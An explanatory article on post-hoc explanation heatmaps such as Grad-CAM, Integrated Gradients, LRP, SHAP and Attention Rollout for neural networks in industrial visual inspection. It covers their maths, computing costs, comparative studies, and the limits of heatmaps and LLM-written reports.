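# Post-hoc explanation methods for deep neural networks in industrial visual inspection

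## How automated visual inspection works and why explanations were added

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to judge whether an item is defective. Factories use it to check welds, castings, circuit boards and printed surfaces, and railway and aircraft operators use it to check parts already in service. Deep neural networks now do much of the judging. These networks have millions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of example images. A trained network produces a score or verdict for each new image, but nobody can tell why it produced that result by reading the parameters.

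Developers often respond by adding a second algorithm that produces a heatmap, an overlay that colours each region of the image by a score, usually how much the region contributed to the network's output. This was still unusual a few years ago. *A Systematic Literature Review on Artificial Intelligence and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hoffmann and Reich, 2023) covered 143 papers on visual quality assurance in manufacturing and found that papers with explanation methods were the rarest kind. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) reviewed 75 studies, though these included medical imaging as well as industry. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a standard procedure of training the strongest classifier available, attaching an explanation method afterwards, and presenting the heatmap as a view into the model's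 reasoning.

### The inspection station

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station with most of the usual parts, which Bosch uses to check fuel-injector needles in series production in India. A motor turns the needle in steps of 20 degrees under an LED bar light. At each of the 18 positions, one camera photographs the seat, where the needle has to seal, and another photographs the shaft, giving 36 images per needle. Turning the needle helps because reflections from the polished metal can hide a scratch in one image that may stand out in the next. Two networks process the images, and the software combines their outputs into a single verdict, OK or NOK ("not OK").

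In many plants, a person rechecks whatever the machine rejects. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes this arrangement for circuit boards at Siemens. A camera system measures each solder joint against limits set by a test engineer. Boards within the limits move on, and the rest go to a manual inspection station, where an operator often finds nothing wrong with them.

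Other systems send people the doubtful cases instead of the rejected ones. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes one for steel surfaces. It sends an image to a human if the network's confidence is below 0.90 or if the scores of its two most likely answers are within 0.10 of each other. The network made two errors on the test images, and both went to review. The system decided only 33 images by itself, about 12% of the total. All 33 decisions were correct, but people still had to review the other 88% or so.

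### Missed defects, false rejects and rare events

An inspection system can fail in two ways. A missed defect is a defective item that the system passes as good, and a false reject is a good item that it flags as defective. Each has its own rate:

- detection rate (also "recall") = defective items flagged ÷ all defective items
- false reject rate = good items flagged ÷ all good items

The two errors are rarely equally serious. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026), a study of electric-shaver inspection at Philips, notes that a false reject wastes a good product, while a missed defect travels further down the line. Pfab and Rothering wanted a second model to clear false alarms before they reached the operator. The target they considered realistic for the shop floor was to remove at least 40% of the false alarms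 while letting through at most 1% of the real defects.

With costs like these, manufacturers tend to set their systems to flag too much. The Bosch station shows how far this can go. When a single detection in any image was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 defective needles in the test and also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones, a false reject rate of 57.6%. Krishnaraj and Chopade then put ten written rules between the networks and the verdict, taken from the company's existing quality standards. One of them tolerates a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels in the lower part of the seat, provided that it lies away from the critical sealing line. The false rejects dropped to 30 needles, or 10.9%, and the system still caught every defective one. (With only 104 defective needles, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%.)

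When defects are rare, even a far lower false reject rate leaves the reviewer with mostly false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 parts are defective, and the system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good parts, the reviewer receives 45 defective parts and 199 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

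The system flags 244 parts, of which 45 are defective, and misses 5 other defective parts. A flagged part therefore has an 18% chance of being defective, compared with 0.5% for a part picked at random, but more than four in five flags are still false alarms. The share of false alarms can be higher on real lines. It is about 99% in the circuit-board data that Pfab and Rothering used, which contain only items the machine had already flagged.

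Ordinary accuracy does not show this. The system in the example classifies 97.96% of parts correctly, but a system that passed every part without inspecting it would score about 99.5%. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance by averaging the share of defective parts flagged and the share of good parts passed. In the example, it is (90% + 98%) ÷ 2 = 94%, compared with 50% for the system that passes everything. Jia and colleagues chose this measure for their work on semiconductor wafers, where about 85% of the labelled examples show no defect pattern.

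Black-box support gives the reviewer of the 244 flagged parts a verdict or score without an explanation, so each flag means only that the part needs another look, which will probably find no defect. It would help to know where on the part the suspected defect lies, what kind of defect it might be, and how far the score stood above the threshold. It would help most to know whether the flag came from the metal itself or from something harmless, such as a reflection or a speck of dust. None of this helps with the 5 missed defects, because nobody reviews a part that the system has passed.

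### From written rules to trained networks

Before neural networks, engineers built inspection software as a pipeline of hand-written steps, and many still do. Such a pipeline might smooth the image, mark every pixel darker than some threshold, discard specks below a certain size, measure what remains and compare it with a limit. Each step has a known purpose and a setting that the engineer can change. These pipelines need little computing power and work well when the lighting stays constant and the defect always looks much the same.

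Hand-written inspection rules work badly outside controlled conditions. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya list the usual causes of trouble as changes in illumination, sensor noise, reflective surfaces and variation among the defects themselves. A threshold that separates a dark scratch from bright steel may fail when the lamp ages or the next batch has a rougher finish. Scratches can also be long or short, faint or deep, and run in any direction, so the engineer has to keep adding exceptions to the rules.

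A convolutional neural network (CNN) replaces the hand-written steps with learned ones. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern. The early layers detect edges and spots, later layers combine these into textures and shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each class, such as "scratch" or "inclusion". Training sets the filters, so the engineer supplies varied, labelled examples of defects instead of describing them. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others, using learned weights known as attention. The small transformer that Jia and colleagues tested divides a 64-by-64-pixel image into 256 patches and updates their lists in twelve successive layers.

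The gain in accuracy is large for variable defects. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya trained four CNNs to sort six kinds of steel-surface defect, and the best reached 99.26% accuracy. When they artificially degraded the test images, however, its accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mildest setting and below 40% at stronger ones. Engineers don't have to describe the defect when they use a network, but the inspection station still has to produce consistent images.

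These networks also need examples of defective parts to learn from, and a good production line makes very few. For the Philips study, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had only 50 real images of three types of printing defect, ten of them showing fingerprints, so they used a generative model to produce more. Artificial defects are a risky substitute, at least when a classifier is trained without real ones. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on purely synthetic defects and tested it on real ones in transport containers. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three anomaly detectors that used the same kind of synthetic noise scored between 0.87 and 0.90.

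An anomaly detector learns mainly or entirely from good parts and measures how far a new part departs from them. EfficientAD, the detector in the Philips pipeline, contains a "teacher" network and a "student" network that learns to reproduce the teacher's internal signals on images of good parts. The student makes errors in reproducing these signals on unfamiliar regions, and the size of the error becomes the region's anomaly score. The scores form an anomaly map, from which many detectors compute the verdict. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from normal samples as the mainstream direction of research, because defects are scarce and supervised networks fail on defect types absent from their training data.

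Anomaly detectors typically don't identify the type of defect, which matters at Philips because a misaligned printing jig and a dusty stencil cause different defects and need different repairs. Their results can also vary widely outside the standard benchmarks. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 19 detectors on photographs of reflective metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. One detector reached a macro F1 of 0.863 (a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) on images with one colour profile and 0.170 on images with another.

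### Two routes to an explanation

In the March 2025 draft of their specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a post-hoc explanation as one that comes from analysing a model after its training or development (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard case is a heatmap for a finished CNN, which a separate procedure produces without changing the model. An inherently interpretable model needs no such addition, because a person can read and check its own computation.

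Access to a model is not enough to make it interpretable. According to ISO/IEC, a structure with millions of parameters is not usually considered intelligible, so a CNN remains opaque even to a factory that has all its weights. A short pipeline of thresholds and measurements would be intelligible. Anomaly maps fall in between. When the inspection result is simply the highest value on the map, the map is part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards, but the network signals used to produce it remain unintelligible.

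### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The version of the specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025 describes why different groups want explanations. Users want to know how much to rely on a system, developers want to find and fix bugs, and providers may need to demonstrate compliance with the law. In a factory, these explanations serve the inspector, the engineer and the assessor, respectively.

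The inspector has one part to judge, often quickly, and wants to know whether the flagged defect is real. At Los Alamos, inspectors used to examine each image in a standalone viewer and log their decisions in a spreadsheet. In the tool that Szklarzewski and colleagues describe, a heatmap marks the suspect area and a second model draws an outline around it. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the outline and makes the final decision on the part. The tool was in initial testing, and the team had not yet measured whether it makes inspection faster or more consistent.

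An engineer debugging the model cares less about any single part and worries more that the network has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature, such as a fixture mark or a lighting pattern, that predicts the label in the training images but is not the defect. One odd heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut, so the engineer has to look for a pattern across hundreds of images and then change the data or the model.

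The assessor decides whether the system may go into use. *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, shows what the assessor might ask for. Under the draft, the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. During testing, the manufacturer should record which features contributed to a decision, with heatmaps where applicable, and review those features before approving the results. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it should monitor the operator's performance as it would for any manual process. The text is not settled, and the European Medicines Agency planned a workshop for the summer of 2026 to gather expert input, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* notice.

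EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction in its concept paper on AI. It treats explainability for development and after-the-fact analysis as a matter of AI assurance, and explainability during operation as a matter of human factors. The distinction is useful in factories too, because an inspector can hold the part up to the light to check whether a highlighted scratch exists, while an assessor can't check the model this way and needs evidence that the highlights correspond to what the network used.

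How much a manufacturer should spend on this evidence depends on the harm a missed defect can cause. Inspections of structural welds, aircraft parts, rails and medical devices are high-stakes because a missed defect can injure or kill someone. High-stakes uses also tend to attract regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In medical manufacturing, *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) proposes decision thresholds that a company can lock and keep under version control. A smudged print on a shaver mostly results in a discarded chassis or an irritated customer, so an explanation is worth running if it saves more in scrap and review time than it costs. For many parts, the stakes depend on the product, as with a cracked solder joint, which leads to a warranty claim in a toy but is a safety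 problem in a brake controller.

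## How explanation heatmaps are computed and what each kind shows

Two heatmaps of the same casting can look nearly identical but measure different things, because the meaning of the colours depends on the algorithm. Attribution methods score image regions by their contribution to a particular output of the model. Some work backwards through the network from the output, some hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, and some follow the attention weights of a transformer. Grad-CAM, the method used most in inspection studies, works backwards from the output.

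### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM to explain CNNs without redesigning or retraining them. An older technique, class activation mapping, worked only on networks with one kind of final layer.

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer. Each filter there produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. At this depth the patterns are complex enough to matter for the verdict, and the grid still records roughly where they are. The calculation has three steps:

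1. Choose a class, such as "scratch", and compute the gradient of its score y with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map Aₖ, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative values with zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

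The software then stretches this small grid to the size of the image and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them.

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with 2×2 cells. The first has a weight of 0.5 and responds in the top left corner, perhaps to a dark line. The second has a weight of −1 and responds in the bottom right corner, perhaps to the even grain of undamaged steel.

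- First map, weighted: 0.5 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]
- Second map, weighted: −1 × [[0, 0], [0, 2]] = [[0, 0], [0, −2]]
- Sum: [[2, 0], [0, −2]]
- After ReLU: [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The heatmap no longer shows the evidence against a scratch, which was as strong as the evidence for one. If the class score were the sum of the four cells, it would be zero, but the inspector would still see a single bright spot.

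Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they reasoned that these probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they found that the maps located objects less well when they kept them. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but in inspection the other class is often "good", and an engineer may well want to know which part of the surface pushed the network towards it.

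Rescaling loses information too. A peak of 2 and a peak of 0.02 both come out bright red, so the colour doesn't show how strong the evidence was. If no cell has a positive value, the map is blank. Jia and colleagues found blank maps mostly on wafers without a defect pattern.

Grad-CAM's resolution is also low. Many CNNs reduce a 224×224-pixel image to final feature maps of 7×7 cells, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. A scratch two pixels wide that runs straight across a cell fills only about 6% of it. Grad-CAM cannot show where in the cell the scratch runs, or whether the network responded to the scratch or to something beside it. Enlarging the map to the size of the image hides this limit, because interpolation smooths the cells into blobs that look more precise than they are.

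The grid size varies between networks. The VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used has a 14×14 map, while one of the transformers in the wafer study ends in a 2×2 map, so each cell covers a quarter of the image. Cutting a large photograph into tiles or giving the network a larger input gives a more detailed heatmap, because each cell then covers less of the part.

### Input gradients and Integrated Gradients

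For finer detail, an engineer can carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed this in 2013. The score of pixel xᵢ is

sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

which is how strongly the class score would react if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A single backward pass gives a value for every pixel. The maps tend to be noisy, with bright specks scattered over the whole part. A later variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps.

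There is a more basic problem, which is that a gradient measures what a small change would do, and this can differ greatly from what the pixel has already contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is responsible for the entire output. The same could happen with a deep scratch. Once the "scratch" score has levelled off, making the scratch a little darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient map may be faint where the evidence is very strong.

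Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along a straight path to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice the software fades the image in from black in steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, so the input now receives full credit. More generally, the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network per image.

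The baseline matters a lot in inspection. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. A dark scratch on bright steel would therefore get little attribution, and most of it would go to the brighter metal around the scratch. An engineer could instead use an image of a defect-free part as the baseline, but the scores would then measure contribution relative to that part.

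The mathematical case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms. One, sensitivity, requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. The 2017 paper also argued that the method was unique in a certain sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they provide four sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

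### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It also works backwards from the output, but it hands out the score itself instead of computing a gradient. The class score is the initial stock of "relevance". Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

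Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 and 2 back to them. The software repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the divisor very small and the result very large, so practical versions modify the rule. Two programs that both offer "LRP" may therefore produce different maps for the same network.

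DeepLIFT, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients, takes the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference image and distributes it across the image's pixels. Lorentz, Aouada and colleagues note in *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps* that the two methods are identical under certain conditions, and that DeepLIFT is often a good approximation of Integrated Gradients that takes less computation.

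Sundararajan and colleagues showed that both methods violate implementation invariance. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that the scores may therefore reflect irrelevant aspects of a model. This could matter in a factory when engineers convert a trained network to run on a device beside the line. Conversion software often merges layers without changing the network's verdicts, but an LRP map could still change.

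### Masking methods

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus described in 2013. The software slides a plain square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position:

score of region r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

If covering the top left corner of the image with a square lowers the "scratch" score from 0.95 to 0.40, occlusion gives that corner a heatmap value of 0.55, the size of the drop. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it fails when the evidence is redundant. If a part has two scratches and either is enough for the verdict, covering one barely changes the score, so both get heatmap values close to zero.

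SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, deals with redundancy by using the Shapley value from game theory. It considers every order in which the n regions of an image could be revealed, records how much region i raises the score when its turn comes, and averages:

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!) × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

The sum runs over all sets S of other regions, and s is the number of regions in S. With the two scratches, whichever one appears first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Even ten regions can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and the number grows very fast as regions are added, so practical versions approximate the values. One such version, Deep SHAP, uses DeepLIFT with a collection of background images as references. In *Explainable AI Methods for Identification of Glue Volume Deficiencies*, Tziolas, Papageorgiou and colleagues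 (2025) applied Deep SHAP to circuit boards, using 100 training images as the background.

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Two heatmaps can therefore differ without either being wrong, because "contribution" has more than one reasonable definition.

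LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour or texture. It hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from which superpixels are visible. The model's coefficients become the heatmap. The result depends heavily on how the software draws the superpixels, and a hairline scratch could easily end up in the same one as the metal around it.

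Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided superpixels by using random masks. RISE creates a small grid of random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies the image by it. After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ (1 ÷ (N × E[M])) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value.

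*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats masking methods as one family, describes a pixel's RISE value as the average prediction when that pixel is included. Suppose four masks, each leaving half the image visible, give "scratch" scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel on the scratch that is visible under the first two masks scores (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85. A pixel on clean metal that is visible under the first and last scores (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the overall average instead of zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

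The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) reports that the soft masks produce smooth maps that are more consistent with human explanations. This makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model.

All of these methods run the network on images unlike any in its training set. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the visible patch is oval, a classifier may label it a balloon. In an image of a steel sheet, a dark covering square might look like a pit or an inclusion, so the result can depend on whether the software fills the hidden area with black, grey or a blur.

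### Attention Rollout

A standard vision transformer has no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, but each of its layers has a matrix A of attention weights, which record the share that each patch takes from each of the others. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to compute the prediction. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced Attention Rollout, a way to trace information from the input up through the layers.

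Transformers have several attention "heads" per layer, and Rollout first averages them. It then mixes the average with the identity matrix I, because each patch also carries its own information forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across all L layers. In the version that Jia and colleagues used:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I, and R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The heatmap is the class token's row of R, arranged as a grid of patches. Suppose 40% of patch B's attention in the first layer goes to patch A, and 60% of the class token's attention in the second layer goes to patch B. Halving these shares gives 0.2 and 0.3, so this route contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Rollout adds up the contributions of all routes from patch A to the class token to get patch A's value in the heatmap.

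Rollout maps can be much finer than Grad-CAM's. The small transformer in the wafer study gives a 16×16 map, with cells of 4×4 pixels. But Rollout doesn't take a class as input, so the map is the same for "scratch" as for "inclusion". It also leaves out most of what a transformer does with information after attention moves it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore presents its results as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the network's internal states.

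Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted LRP to transformers to produce heatmaps specific to a chosen class, which Rollout cannot do. Their method weights each attention matrix by its gradient and its relevance for that class, keeps the positive values, and multiplies the results across layers, much as Rollout does.

### Cost and detail in inspection studies

The methods differ by a factor of thousands in computing cost.

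| Method | Computation per image | Smallest region it can score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass, one partial backward pass | One cell of the last feature map |
| Input gradient | One forward pass, one backward pass | One pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 calls | One pixel |
| LRP | One forward pass, one backward pass | One pixel |
| Occlusion | One forward pass per position | Roughly the covering square |
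| LIME | One forward pass per random sample | One superpixel |
| Deep SHAP | Comparison with a set of background images | One pixel |
| RISE | 4,000 forward passes in the wafer study | Roughly one mask cell |
| Attention Rollout | One forward pass and some matrix products | One patch |

Grad-CAM takes little compute, which helps explain its popularity. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya show operators a Grad-CAM map beside each verdict on a steel surface. Tziolas and colleagues used Grad-CAM alongside Deep SHAP. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM with FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the layers. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to three of their four networks, used Rollout for the fourth, and ran RISE on all four as a check. They also describe other recent wafer work that combined Grad-CAM with LIME in one case and with Integrated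 Gradients and occlusion in another.

At Bosch, Forcher, Menold and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI methods for Classification Tasks in Visual Inspection*, tested three gradient-based methods on coating failures in fuel-injection parts. Besides the plain input gradient, they included deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which both alter the gradient on its way back through the network to get a clearer picture. They scored each method on three measures:

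| Method | Sensitivity | Resistance to noise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.000 | 0.668 | 1.000 |
| Deconvolution | −0.050 | 0.358 | 0.586 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.549 |

To measure sensitivity, Forcher and colleagues changed each image very slightly in the direction given by the explanation, measured how far the class probability fell, and divided that drop by the drop for the exact gradient. The input gradient therefore scores 1 by construction, and the column only shows how far the other two differ from it. The noise measure compares a map with a blurred copy of itself, so smooth maps score better whether or not they are correct.

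Guided backpropagation scored zero on sensitivity, but it gave the cleanest maps and marked all three faulty areas on the example part. The team found no clear winner between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and ruled out only deconvolution.

The Luxembourg study by Lorentz and colleagues measured something else, which is how well the heatmaps match the defects that people had outlined on steel sheets. They trained a CNN to 89% accuracy and used 1,984 images of defects that it had classified with at least 90% confidence. The score is

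heat inside the defect ÷ (heat inside + distance-weighted heat outside)

where heat just outside the defect counts for very little. This suits blurry methods, since a blob that spills over the edges of a scratch loses few points. The best median scores in the paper's table were:

| Method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) | 0.834 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.833 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 repetitions | 0.806 |
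| ScoreCAM (weights feature maps by masking) | 0.798 |
| DeepLIFT, black reference | 0.766 |
| Input gradient | 0.678 |
| DeepLIFT, blurred reference | 0.456 |

The paper's text calls DeepLIFT with a black reference the best method, which contradicts these numbers. The table is more detailed and so seems more reliable, but the ranking is still somewhat uncertain. Seemingly minor details also had large effects. Replacing the black reference with a blurred image lowered DeepLIFT's score by 0.31, and SmoothGrad's score fell from 0.806 to 0.572 when the software kept negative values instead of setting them to zero. Methods that need only one forward and one backward pass processed more than 50 images per second on a modest graphics card.

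In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek compared a CNN with a vision transformer at the company FieldBox. On images of castings, the transformer made a prediction in 25 milliseconds and the CNN in 51, but explanations took longer on the transformer. Grad-CAM took 89 milliseconds and occlusion 160 on the CNN, while Rollout took 291 and LRP 266 on the transformer. Rollout should need little computation in theory, so the implementation probably accounts for much of its running time.

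Elion and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM over occlusion for CNNs because it was faster and its highlights were tighter. For transformers, they recommend LRP over Rollout because LRP is class-specific. They judged the maps by eye on a few examples, so their recommendations are more a practitioner's opinion than a measurement.

The slower methods are hard to use on a moving line. Tziolas and colleagues needed about 55 milliseconds on a graphics processor to classify the four circuits on a board, and Grad-CAM was about as fast. Deep SHAP took about 5 seconds, or 37 seconds without the graphics processor. The researchers still found Deep SHAP more informative, because it shows evidence for and against each class in different colours. RISE would be even slower. At FieldBox's 51 milliseconds per pass, 4,000 passes run one after another would take almost three and a half minutes, though processing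 images in batches would shorten this. A factory could reasonably run Grad-CAM live and keep the slower methods for development and for disputed parts.

### Attribution maps, anomaly maps and segmentations

Only a segmentation is meant to mark the defect on a part, but an inspector will naturally assume that any coloured patch does.

An attribution map scores what moved the classifier. The highlighted region may be the defect, part of it, or something else entirely.

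An anomaly map scores how much each region differs from normal parts, regardless of the cause. *Robust Anomaly Map Assisted Multiple Defect Detection with Supervised Classification Techniques* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2022) uses maps made with DRAEM, which contains two networks. The first learns to repair artificially damaged images so that they look like good parts. The second compares the original with the repaired version and marks the anomalous regions. A classifier trained only on anomaly maps detected 90% of small defects on a Philips toothbrush shaft, compared with 79% for one trained on the photographs. But the map-trained classifier assigned only 47% to the right defect type, compared with 60% for the photograph-trained one.

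A segmentation labels each pixel as defect or not. The model usually learns this from outlines drawn by people, and anyone can check whether its output is correct by comparing it with the part. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Attribution maps score poorly on this measure. In the study by Jia and colleagues, which used photographs of industrial products with known defect outlines, the maps had average IoU values between 0.10 and 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match.

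An attribution can have a sharp outline without being a segmentation of the defect. *SolderNet* (Gunraj, Guerrier and colleagues, 2022) presents explanations of solder-joint verdicts as white outlines with small heatmaps inside them. The outlines enclose what its explanation method, GSInquire, identifies as critical to the network's decision. In one example, the outline enclosed a splash of solder beside a well-formed joint, so it coincided with the defect. In another, it enclosed damage to both the pad and the board, but the heatmap inside was strongest on the pad. An inspector who read that heatmap as a map of the damage would underestimate the damage to the board.

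A network can look at the right region but use the wrong feature. All the boards in the glue study had red glue in the same pattern, and accuracy dropped noticeably when Tziolas and colleagues distorted the colours. A heatmap that highlights the glue would look the same whether the network had learned to judge the amount of glue or its shade of red. An anomaly map or a segmentation would highlight the glue as well. Because all these maps show only location, the engineer has to change the colour and see whether the prediction changes.

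An attribution map can highlight the wrong region even when the network's verdict is correct. Comparing it with a good anomaly map or segmentation, which would mark the real defect, reveals the mismatch but not its cause. The network may have used a shortcut, or the attribution method may have highlighted the wrong place. Jia and colleagues show a wafer with a cluster of defects in the centre, which one of their CNNs classified correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner, while occlusion of the same network highlighted the centre. The network therefore seems to have used the right region, but confirming this requires a test of faithfulness.

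The last case is a missed defect that the heatmap leaves unmarked. In the earlier 2×2 example, the top left cell contained evidence for a scratch and the bottom right cell contained equally strong evidence against it. If the evidence against were slightly stronger, the network would pass the part as good. A Grad-CAM map for the class "good" reverses the signs, so it would highlight the bottom right cell and leave the scratch blank. The map for "scratch" would still highlight the scratch, but software that explains only the winning class never displays that map.

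Dong and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. For a defect that the network had missed, Grad-CAM's maps for "defect" and "good" were roughly complementary, and the "defect" map covered the damaged area. FullGrad's maps for the two classes were almost identical. An inspection system could therefore compute the "defect" map for every part it passes. However, a bright spot on such a map is weak evidence by itself, because rescaling can make any peak look strong.

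An anomaly map is less helpful for a missed defect if the system judges the part by the map's highest value. The system passed the part because no region reached the threshold, so a display that uses the same threshold is also blank. A separate segmentation model might find the defect because it does not depend on the classifier's score, but it can also miss it. On all three kinds of map, an unmarked surface means only that no score was high enough to display.

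### Written explanations

Some systems add a sentence or a short report to the heatmap, typically written by a large language model. The language model's input determines what the text can explain.

In the steel-inspection system by Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, the language model writes a report from a short record of the defect class, the confidence, the margin over the second most likely class, the severity, the recommended decision and some metadata. It does not receive the image or the heatmap. A separate program then checks the report against the record and substitutes a fixed template if they disagree. All 100 test reports passed, and each took 1.66 seconds on average.

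This design prevents the language model from changing a verdict or contradicting the record. But the record contains no information about why the network chose "scratch", so the reports don't either. Even the severity comes from a fixed list that rates every scratch as low and every rolled-in scale defect as high, regardless of size. The perfect score means that the text matched the record, and a well-written report on a wrong verdict would also get one.

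A system can instead give the photograph to a model that handles both images and text, and ask it why the part is defective. The answer will probably be more specific, such as that a long dark scratch crosses the upper left of the surface, and it may be true. But the model generates this answer from the picture and its own training, without access to the classifier's calculations. The explanation could still describe the scratch if the classifier had reacted to a reflection in the opposite corner.

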